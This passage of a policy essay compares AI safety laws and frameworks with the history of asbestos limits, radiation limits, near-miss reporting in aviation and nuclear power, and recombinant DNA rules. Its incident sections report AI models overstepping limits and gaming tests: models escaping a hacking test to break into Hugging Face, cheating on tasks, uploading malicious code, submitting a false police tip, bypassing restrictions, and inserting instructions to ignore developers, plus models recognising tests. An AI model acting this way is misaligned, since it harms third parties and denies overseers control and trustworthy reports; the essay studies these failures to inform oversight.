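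The limits also protected companies in court. A manufacturer whose product had injured a worker could argue that it expected exposures to stay below the TLV and had reason to think those levels were safe. Castleman and Ziem trace this "TLV defense" to 1935, when industrialists faced claims of hundreds of millions of dollars for lung disease caused by dust. Their plan called for approved standards that would "act as a defense against personal injury suits". The plan is unusually direct evidence for part of the legitimation charge, because in it industrialists stated that they wanted safety standards for legal protection. It doesn't show how much dust-producing work continued as a result.

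### Why most of the limits froze

In 1980 the Supreme Court made the limits harder to change. OSHA had tried to cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It argued that the evidence showed no safe level and that 1 was the lowest employers could feasibly reach. The Court rejected the new limit because OSHA hadn't first shown that the old one left workers at significant risk. It suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death would count as significant.

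OSHA tried to update its whole list in 1989. It lowered 212 limits and added 164 new ones, mostly by adopting ACGIH's latest values, and estimated that this would prevent 683 deaths a year. The chemical manufacturers' trade association supported the rule. Other companies sued because it covered so many substances at once, and unions sued because they thought some of the limits were too weak. Together they challenged only 23 of the rule's 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428. The court said OSHA had to explain the risk from each substance and the choice of each limit, and show that employers in each industry could comply.

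Each of these demands was reasonable by itself, but OSHA had adopted the 1971 limits without meeting any of them. It now needed far more evidence to replace a limit than it had needed to impose it. The default for workplace chemicals was therefore a list from 1968, and the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that whoever controls the default assumptions in risk regulation controls the conclusions.

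OSHA tried again in 1995 with a list of 60 priority substances. It narrowed the list to 20 and then to seven, studied the seven for several years, and issued no new limits. It said that exposure to some of them had already fallen, and that finishing the analysis for others would have taken too many staff. The old limits stayed in place although hardly anyone defended them. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, told the Labor Department in 2011 that it supported updating them.

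Adopting them was not necessarily a mistake. Until 1971, no federal regulation covered hazards in general industry, and an outdated limit that employers must obey may protect workers more than a better one that is voluntary.

### How the asbestos limit fell

Asbestos was an exception. Its American limit fell by a factor of 120 in 23 years. The table gives the limits in fibres per cubic centimetre (equivalent to fibres per millilitre).

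| Date | Limit | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|
| May 1971 | 12 | OSHA's adoption of the 1968 TLVs |
| December 1971 | 5 | A petition from the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, and a warning from government researchers |
| June 1972 | 5, then 2 from July 1976 | The six-month life of the December limit, and a recommendation from government researchers |
| November 1983 | 0.5 | A petition from 17 unions, though a court struck the limit down four months later |
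| June 1986 | 0.2 | Full rulemaking after the failed 1983 limit |
| August 1994 | 0.1 | A 1988 court ruling in a case that unions and industry had both brought |

The first limit was out of date when OSHA adopted it. According to Lemen and Landrigan, ACGIH had itself moved to 5 fibres the month before. The AFL-CIO then asked for 2, which was already the British limit, and relied on a report by Irving Selikoff, whose studies of insulation workers had made the danger widely known. Martonik, Nash and Grossman (2001), in *The History of OSHA's Asbestos Rulemakings*, describe how little OSHA had to prove then. The explanation OSHA published with the 1972 standard was two pages long and cited no specific study.

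Progress then slowed. OSHA proposed a limit of 0.5 in 1975 but dropped it after companies called it unachievable and four senators and two congressmen objected. In 1976, government researchers recommended 0.1, the lowest level that ordinary microscopes could reliably measure. When OSHA set the limit at 0.2 in 1986, it conceded that workers would still face a significant risk but said a lower limit wasn't feasible. The court asked why not, since most of the exposed workers were car mechanics who were already below 0.1 when they cleaned brakes. OSHA adopted the 0.1 limit in 1994, 18 years after the researchers recommended it.

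In *Occupational Exposure to Asbestos, Tremolite, Anthophyllite and Actinolite* (1990), OSHA estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at the limit of 2 would lead to 64 cancer deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 7 at 0.2 and 3.4 at 0.1. If risk rose in proportion to dose, the original limit of 12 would have meant about 380 deaths per 1,000, although the proportion probably wouldn't hold at such high doses. The present limit of 0.1 still leaves more than three times the risk that OSHA treats as clearly significant.

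Most of these cuts began with a petition or a lawsuit from outside OSHA. Few other chemicals had killed thousands of workers and drawn campaigns from unions and a famous doctor. American asbestos consumption fell from over 700,000 tons a year in the 1960s and 1970s to 14,600 in 2000, which Lemen and Landrigan attribute to injured workers' lawsuits as well as the rules.

### What the AI laws take from company frameworks

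Williams and Freund trace AI laws in California, New York and the European Union to company frameworks. These laws differ in how much detail they give about what a framework should contain.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, protect model weights and use outside assessors. But they choose the thresholds and safeguards themselves, and can change them if they publish the revised framework and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

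Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. One essay guessed that delaying a model would cost Anthropic $2 billion a day. At that rate, the maximum penalty would equal the cost of a 43-second delay.

SB 53 does make it illegal for a company to break its own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done so by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Although this was an allegation and not an enforcement action, it shows a problem with the law's approach, which gives companies a reason to write vague promises because they may be fined for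 breaking clear ones.

A company may also put its more ambitious promises in a different document from the one the law requires. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Anthropic remained free to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it dropped that policy's general pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

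New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred companies from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law drops the ban and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

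The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of their own frameworks. Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. A company that signs must assess the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, and it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code sets much of what a framework must cover, but leaves the company to decide how much risk to accept.

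The European Commission can challenge that decision. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has allowed it to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The lack of a long enforcement record is weak evidence of how the Commission will use these powers, because they are so new.

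### The federal position

The US government has relied mainly on executive action. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued in October that this amounted to licensing in practice.

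The argument rests on how the government behaved that summer. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI did. A developer that had seen a rival forced to withdraw models would be unwise to treat a request as optional. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. If officials have a standard for approving models, outsiders can't tell whether it is weak or whether it is the same for every company.

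Amodei writes that another federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, advocated steps like Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry. White House encouragement may persuade companies to let evaluators in, but it doesn't give evaluators a legal right to stay.

Amodei wants Congress to create firmer duties through a law with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader requirement to pace the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing ever more capable successors. SB 53 already covers some of the first principle. The speed limit and the pacing rule would be much bigger changes, because they would restrict what a company may build even if it had published an excellent framework and followed it.

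The most contested question is whether a federal law should override state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of a single national rule reasonably argue that a developer sells the same model in every state, so fifty sets of requirements could be costly without making anyone safer.

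Amodei opposed the 2025 attempt, which would have overridden state rules without creating federal ones. He now says that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier safety, but sees more room for overriding state rules on issues such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. Workplace safety law offers some support for their view. States with their own approved programs may set stricter exposure limits than OSHA's, and California has updated many limits that remain unchanged at the federal level.

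Amodei also argues that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for negligence. This would rule out an AI version of the TLV defense. It matters most if the legal standard turns out to be weak, because injured people could still ask a court to apply a better one.

### Which AI standards could freeze

OSHA's limits stayed the same because the government adopted specific numbers and then needed much stronger evidence to change them. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't set a capability threshold, so they can't lock in a weak one. Their weakness is instead that a company can lower its own standard and still comply with the law.

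The laws do use numerical thresholds to determine which companies they cover, and these could become outdated. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about a ninth as many in two years, and a developer that had trained nothing larger would not be covered. California requires a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year, but the legislature has to enact them. In the EU, the Commission itself can adjust the equivalent threshold.

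The closest parallel to the TLVs may be a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies can rely on the Code of Practice only until such a standard exists. A company that meets the standard is legally presumed to have fulfilled the duties it covers. Industry experts usually do much of the drafting, as they did at ACGIH, because they know the technology best. Castleman and Ziem's findings suggest checking whether the drafters disclose who pays them and whether outsiders can see the data behind each requirement.

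In the United States, the risk depends on what Congress does. If Congress set a speed limit using a measure of progress fixed in the statute, such as a perplexity score, developers could find ways around it long before Congress agreed on a replacement. A law that only required companies to publish frameworks and barred states from requiring more would be worse, because companies could keep loosening their standards and states could not impose stricter ones.

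Congress could reduce the danger by letting an agency revise the thresholds on the same kind of evidence it used to set them, and by setting an expiry date for the first ones. OSHA's asbestos rules suggest that a deadline can work. The agency's emergency limit of December 1971 could last only six months, and Martonik and colleagues note that it finished a permanent standard in 183 days, whereas some later standards took more than ten years. But if the deadline passed without a replacement, developers would have no legal threshold.

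## Whether harm shows in time to correct the rules

The unions that petitioned OSHA over asbestos could point to workers who were already ill, most of whom had started breathing the dust decades earlier. This delay between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of harm is called latency. The longer it is, the more people can be hurt by an exposure limit that is too high before anyone can prove the limit should be lower.

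### Asbestos deaths

Lung cancer usually appears 20 to 25 years after a person's first exposure to asbestos, and mesothelioma about 40 years after. Gee and Greenberg compared British asbestos imports with a 1999 forecast of mesothelioma deaths among men, and the two peaks are 50 to 60 years apart. The forecast was about right on timing. Britain had roughly 2,500 mesothelioma deaths a year through the 2010s, and the number has only recently begun to fall.

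Latency also makes it hard to tell whether controls are working. After a factory cuts its dust, the first workers to fall ill are those who breathed the older, dustier air, because any disease caused by the cleaner air takes years to appear. In 1965 a study of men from the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory suggested that the hazards to life might have been "completely eliminated", but few of the men had worked in the cleaner conditions long enough to develop lung cancer. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna".

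Individual cases eventually forced a change. In 1982 British television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had mesothelioma after working for a few months at an asbestos factory in Yorkshire. The government responded by adopting the recommendations of its 1979 inquiry, and by 1984 it had cut the limit for white asbestos to a quarter of the 1969 level.

William Nicholson, George Perkel and Irving Selikoff estimated in 1982 that 27.5 million Americans had worked with or near asbestos since 1940, and the American limit that year was still 20 times today's. The European Union agreed on a ban in 1999, when forecasters expected about 250,000 more mesothelioma cases there over 35 years. The ban could do little to prevent most of those cases, because the people had already inhaled the fibres.

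### Cancer among atomic bomb survivors

The delay between radiation exposure and cancer is easier to measure in the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because nearly all of them received their dose on a known day. Researchers have followed about 120,000 people, including some who were outside the cities, since 1950. Extra leukaemia cases began to appear about two years after the bombings and peaked after six to eight. Extra solid cancers, such as those of the lung, breast and stomach, took about ten years to appear and continued to appear for the rest of the survivors' lives.

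Researchers attributed about 94 leukaemia deaths up to 2000 and about 850 solid cancers between 1958 and 1998 to the radiation. In the late 1950s the leukaemia rate was falling, but most of the cancers were still to come, so someone who looked only at leukaemia then might have thought the worst was over.

In 1990, 45 years after the atomic bombings, the International Commission on Radiological Protection lowered its recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. Most countries follow the commission's advice. It made the change largely because longer follow-up of survivors and better estimates of their doses showed a higher cancer risk than it had assumed. By then, about four million people worldwide had jobs in which employers monitored their exposure to man-made radiation.

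Correcting the limit late probably did much less harm than it did with asbestos, because most radiation workers received doses far below the old limit. Employers had been under pressure to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, a rule that gives some protection even when the limit is wrong.

### A catastrophe without early cases

Asbestos and radiation harmed people one at a time, so the first cases gave some warning of later ones. An AI catastrophe might be a single event with no smaller cases before it. The only record would then be the years without one, and a few such years are very weak evidence of safety.

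If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a quiet run would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After three years: 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

After ten years: 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Anthropic published the first scaling policy a little over three years ago. Three years without a catastrophe show only, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk has been below about 63%. Hardly anyone thinks it has been that high, but their reasons must rest on something other than the absence of a catastrophe. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without one. Lowering it to 4 in a million, the yearly risk that a nuclear-style safety goal would allow for an event that kills a billion people, would take about 750,000 years.

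The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is implausible for a technology whose capabilities are growing quickly. Suppose the expected number of catastrophes doubles each year. Three years without a catastrophe rule out an expected total much above 3 for that period, because the chance of seeing none would then be below 5%. But the total could still be as high as 3, with about 1.7 of it in the third year. The fourth year would then have about 3.4 expected catastrophes and a 97% chance of at least one.

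If the doubling continued for ten quiet years, the bound for the next year would still be about 95%, because each new year would be as dangerous as all the earlier ones combined. Better safeguards could make the risk fall, but no one could tell from the quiet years alone whether it was rising or falling.

### How airlines and reactors learn from near misses

Airlines and nuclear plants also can't wait until they have had enough disasters to judge their rules by, so they study precursors, which are smaller failures that could have led to an accident. Both industries learned to do this after each had ignored a precursor.

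In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to begin their approach. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The government then set up a national system for reporting such incidents. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports.

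The accident at Three Mile Island had a precursor too. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. They discovered the problem in about 20 minutes, with the reactor at only 9% power, and the core was unharmed. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. The company still hadn't sent plants new instructions when operators at Three Mile Island made that mistake 18 months later.

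The NRC now calculates how close each serious failure came to an accident. Its analysts start from what went wrong and estimate the chance that the remaining safety systems would also have failed. They count an event as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million. For the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, the chance was about 6 in 1,000. If a country's reactors had ten events that serious each year, analysts would expect 0.06 damaged cores a year and would know about the problem long before a core melted.

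### The Hugging Face break-in

AI companies had their own precursor in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot". No one had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and much of the break-in came from their attempts to cheat on a test of hacking ability.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw copies of a model leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which should have been possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert about the messages on June 27, and that the staff on call let the test continue. When the activity caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it didn't understand the significance of what the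 first team had seen. They fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the tests. OpenAI uncovered the wider activity only after another alert on July 19, almost eight weeks after the first sightings.

This resembles what happened between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, except that at OpenAI everyone who needed the warning worked for the same company. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its compulsory monitoring now also covers tests in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

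OpenAI also learned that this happened partly because the copies kept trying riskier methods when a task seemed impossible. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the copies discussed in their messages. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and at the end of July it reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In one, Claude Mythos 5, which had been told it was in a simulation, uploaded malicious code to a public software library. The code stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

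That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic used to review most test transcripts only by sampling them after the tests ended. It now uses an automated system that can block a model's attempt to escape from a test before the action runs, end the task, and alert a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm that each hacking test is isolated from the internet and that its tasks can be solved.

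### The false police tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages in a test. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports.

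Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after it was sent, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip was sent, and the public two days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. The mistake did little harm because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, not because of Anthropic's precautions.

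The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or bypassed a restriction to reach paid data. Some of the sites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company is also changing how it trains its models.

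### What companies have to report

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, the earliest from the previous October. In one, an unreleased model had inserted directions to ignore developer messages into its own notes. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish future incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including many that involve other organizations, can take longer. These deadlines would have done little to shorten the delay in disclosing the false police tip, because most of it came before anyone knew there was something to disclose.

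California's SB 53 requires less than these voluntary reports provide. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the law's definition of such an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This deception doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

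The false police tip almost certainly falls outside that definition. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and lawyers could argue about whether it meets the exception. New York's 72-hour deadline will be shorter, but it will be of little use for incidents the law doesn't cover.

The EU's rules also focus on actual harm, but cover more kinds. Under the Code of Practice, a company should send a first report within two days if its model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death and within 15 for other serious harm. The break-in at Hugging Face would be much more likely to qualify under these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet its Californian and European duties, including its response to incidents.

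Aviation's reporting system works because it collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. California will publish anonymized summaries of the reports it receives, which is a useful start, but no AI law yet requires developers to report ordinary near misses. Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

### Near misses and tests in place of outcomes

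AI companies changed their practices within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, whereas asbestos limits took decades to catch up with the disease. For accidents in which a model escapes its developer's control, near misses can therefore prompt some of the corrections that deaths prompted for asbestos. Developers can also turn near misses into tests. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when Anthropic recreated its incidents in simulation, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to a still alarming 31% to 33% in newer models.

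Many security experts say that basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents, and they are probably right. This suggests that the incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of dangerous AI. But the failure at Three Mile Island began with an ordinary valve, and an industry that makes basic mistakes with its present models may well make them with more dangerous ones.

Nobody can yet calculate the probability of a catastrophe from AI near misses. The NRC's analysts know which safety systems keep a stuck valve from leading to a melted core, and they have data on how often each one fails. There is no comparable account of what kept the Hugging Face break-in from becoming a catastrophe. One expert could put the chance of it becoming one at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10 million, and neither could prove the other wrong.

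Near misses reveal some dangers much better than others. Someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack and then gives up may leave nothing in the logs that looks like an incident. A model that was good at hiding its actions would generate fewer reports, so a fall in reported incidents could mean that models have become safer or that they have become better at hiding what they do.

Capability tests help with some of this, because a company can discover that a model could help someone build a weapon before anyone has tried. The asbestos industry had no equivalent. But risk also depends on how a model behaves, and a model may recognize when its behavior is being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company declined to publish full results from one set of tests because the model had shown many signs of knowing it was being tested. Nine months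 later, the same model sent the false tip to the police.

The most useful addition would be for developers to publish the rate of incidents for each generation of models, counted the same way each time. Anthropic's wider search found four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts, though that figure is crude because most of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking tests. If someone other than the developer could check the count, outsiders could see whether the rate was rising while there was still time to change the rules.

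## What recombinant DNA's safety record proves

Biologists who splice DNA have a much longer safety record than AI developers. In 1983, when thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones, Bernard Talbot of the US National Institutes of Health wrote that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard (*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). More than forty years later, the technique has caused no known epidemic or comparable disaster. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed. Proof that someone had engineered the virus would change this record completely, but no such proof exists.

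Recombinant DNA's safety record is the best historical answer to the legitimation charge's claim that the expansion was a mistake. Scientists largely wrote their own rules for the research, the rules let it expand, and the expansion seems to have gone well.

### From Asilomar to the guidelines

About 150 people from 15 countries, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide how to end the previous year's moratorium. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), by the NIH director who later issued the guidelines, describes a disorderly argument in which specialists feared that strangers would restrict their field. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and suggested that even the secretary of labor might gain authority over their work. This made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next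 morning they agreed overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter asking for the moratorium.

In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed matching containment to the estimated risk. They expected the first estimates to be rough and to improve with experience.

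The NIH guidelines of 1976 applied this principle through two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment relied on organisms that were unlikely to survive if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. EK2 and EK3 required weakened versions of K-12. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama developed a weakened strain that needed nutrients rarely found outside a laboratory and was vulnerable to sunlight and bile.

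An EK2 strain had to be weak enough that no more than 1 in 100 million cells could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. Ten litres of dense culture might contain 10 trillion bacteria, so even at that rate 100,000 could preserve it. This helps explain why the NIH required special approval for certain experiments above 10 litres.

The guidelines also banned some experiments outright, including cloning genes for the most potent toxins and deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment.

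### The evidence for loosening the rules

In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. It then revised its guidelines about every three months. By August 1982 it had exempted many more experiments, reduced the need for prior approval, and replaced its bans with case-by-case review.

Much of the evidence concerned K-12. At Asilomar, the British bacteriologists Ephraim Anderson and William Smith presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids (small loops of DNA) to other gut bacteria. The meeting moved too fast for most participants to absorb these results. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA couldn't make it cause disease.

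Curtiss reached a similar conclusion that year. In 1974 he had argued for tighter restrictions on some experiments in a 16-page memorandum to hundreds of colleagues, and had promised to stop some of his own. After working on the weakened strains, he told the NIH that putting foreign DNA into K-12 posed no danger to people. His change of mind is better evidence than the opinion of someone who had always opposed the restrictions.

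Viral DNA was a harder case, because bacteria carrying it might spread a virus, or cancer, by a new route. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH tested this with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumors in rodents. They put its complete DNA into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. If the bacteria could release working viral DNA into the animals, the mice should have become infected and developed antibodies, but none did.

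The team also tested the recombinant DNA without the bacteria. A single copy of the viral DNA didn't infect mice while joined to a plasmid, but it could once enzymes had cut it free. Two copies joined end to end could infect some mice when injected, because a cell could rebuild a complete viral genome from them, but they were far less infectious than polyoma itself. The experiments showed that the risk was much smaller than feared, though not zero for every arrangement of the DNA.

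The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, ran its own polyoma tests. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, report that none of its recombinants infected cultured mouse cells as readily as polyoma DNA did, and that most were much less infectious.

The NIH first relaxed its rules substantially in 1978, before some of this evidence was available. It relied mostly on expert judgement and the earlier work on K-12. A workshop at Ascot in England had concluded that January that cloning viral DNA was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. The American polyoma results appeared in journals in 1979, and the NIH proposed its formal program of risk assessment in April of that year.

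Competition mattered too. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, EMBO's advisers intended their risk experiments partly to reduce regulation. In late 1977 French officials approved an experiment with viral DNA in a P3 laboratory, while American rules still required P4. That December, an EMBO representative told an NIH hearing that the American rules were too strict. *The New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing work that Americans couldn't. The scientists who interpreted the evidence therefore had a strong interest in weaker rules. But if the mice in the polyoma tests had become infected, it would have been very hard to argue for loosening the rules on viral DNA.

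### Good rules, a small hazard or luck

The relaxations provide a rough test of whether strict containment prevented disaster. If it did, infections should have risen as the rules loosened and the research multiplied, probably first among laboratory workers. No such pattern appeared. Together with the work on K-12, this suggests that most of the experiments had never been very dangerous. Talbot thought scientists had initially overestimated the hazards, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) calls the fears of 1975 "greatly overstated".

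This conclusion doesn't extend to every recombinant organism. The NIH relaxed the rules most for experiments that looked safe, so the record provides little evidence of what would have happened if the agency had treated dangerous pathogens the same way. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single mouse gene to mousepox virus had made it deadly to naturally resistant mice, and even to some vaccinated ones. Imperiale and Casadevall note that the NIH has strengthened its guidelines in some areas and relaxed them in others. Strict rules may have prevented serious accidents in the riskier work, but there is no comparison group to confirm this.

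Luck is harder to rule out from the record alone. By the calculation used earlier for AI, fifty years without a disaster would still allow a yearly risk of about 6%. The true risk looks much lower because K-12 survives poorly in people, and researchers tried to make it spread a virus and failed. The record adds to this biological evidence.

Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the lack of harm since then, or by the benefits of the research, because the participants could foresee neither. He is right about how to judge their decision. Given what they knew in 1975, it still looks reasonable, because they started with strict containment that they could loosen later. This caused some delay and some expensive construction, such as a high-containment facility at EMBO's sister laboratory in Heidelberg that was soon obsolete. But what happened afterwards is obviously relevant to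 whether the expansion was a mistake.

The rules probably did help the research to expand. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied the danger. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. They might have approved it under other rules, but having a detailed and fairly strict set to start from must have made approval easier.

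Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached the floor of either chamber. Talbot attributes this to disagreement about what the bills should contain. The guidelines may also have made a law seem less urgent.

Recombinant DNA therefore seems to fit much of the legitimation charge, because the research expanded under a safety regime that scientists had designed and that helped make it acceptable. However, the case lacks evidence that the expansion was a mistake.

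### What Asilomar left out

The good record mostly concerns accidents. On the eve of the Asilomar meeting, one of its working groups urged an international ban on altering microbes for military purposes. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how the organizers kept this proposal out of the final statement. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told participants that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting wasn't designed to address that question. Berg instead offered a vaguer sentence saying that some experiments shouldn't be done with the containment then available.

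By the time of the Asilomar conference, the Soviet Union had already started a secret program to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the conference, but it had no system for verifying compliance. Asilomar's containment rules were meant for cooperative scientists and could not stop a government that wanted to make a weapon. Nobody is known to have used a recombinant weapon, but Asilomar had little to do with that.

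The 1976 guidelines also didn't cover private companies, although Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had applied for a patent on the technique in 1974, the year they signed the letter calling for a moratorium. In 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary scheme for companies, and 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983. Some also asked the NIH to review plans for making insulin and other proteins on a large scale. No known disaster resulted from leaving companies outside the rules, but for several years the public depended on companies' willingness to cooperate.

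The hardest objection concerns consent. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, that researchers trying to control cancer should accept some risk, even if five or ten people lost their lives. Watson replied that the dead might easily be people with no connection to the experiments or the fame they brought.

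In 1975 the activist group Science for the People sent the conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists couldn't wisely regulate the technology alone. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. Participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter. The website GMWatch (2025) quotes Baltimore's 1974 explanation that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". It also quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who said the meeting had focused "on the means, not the ends". GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified crops, but Baltimore's words support its point about self-regulation.

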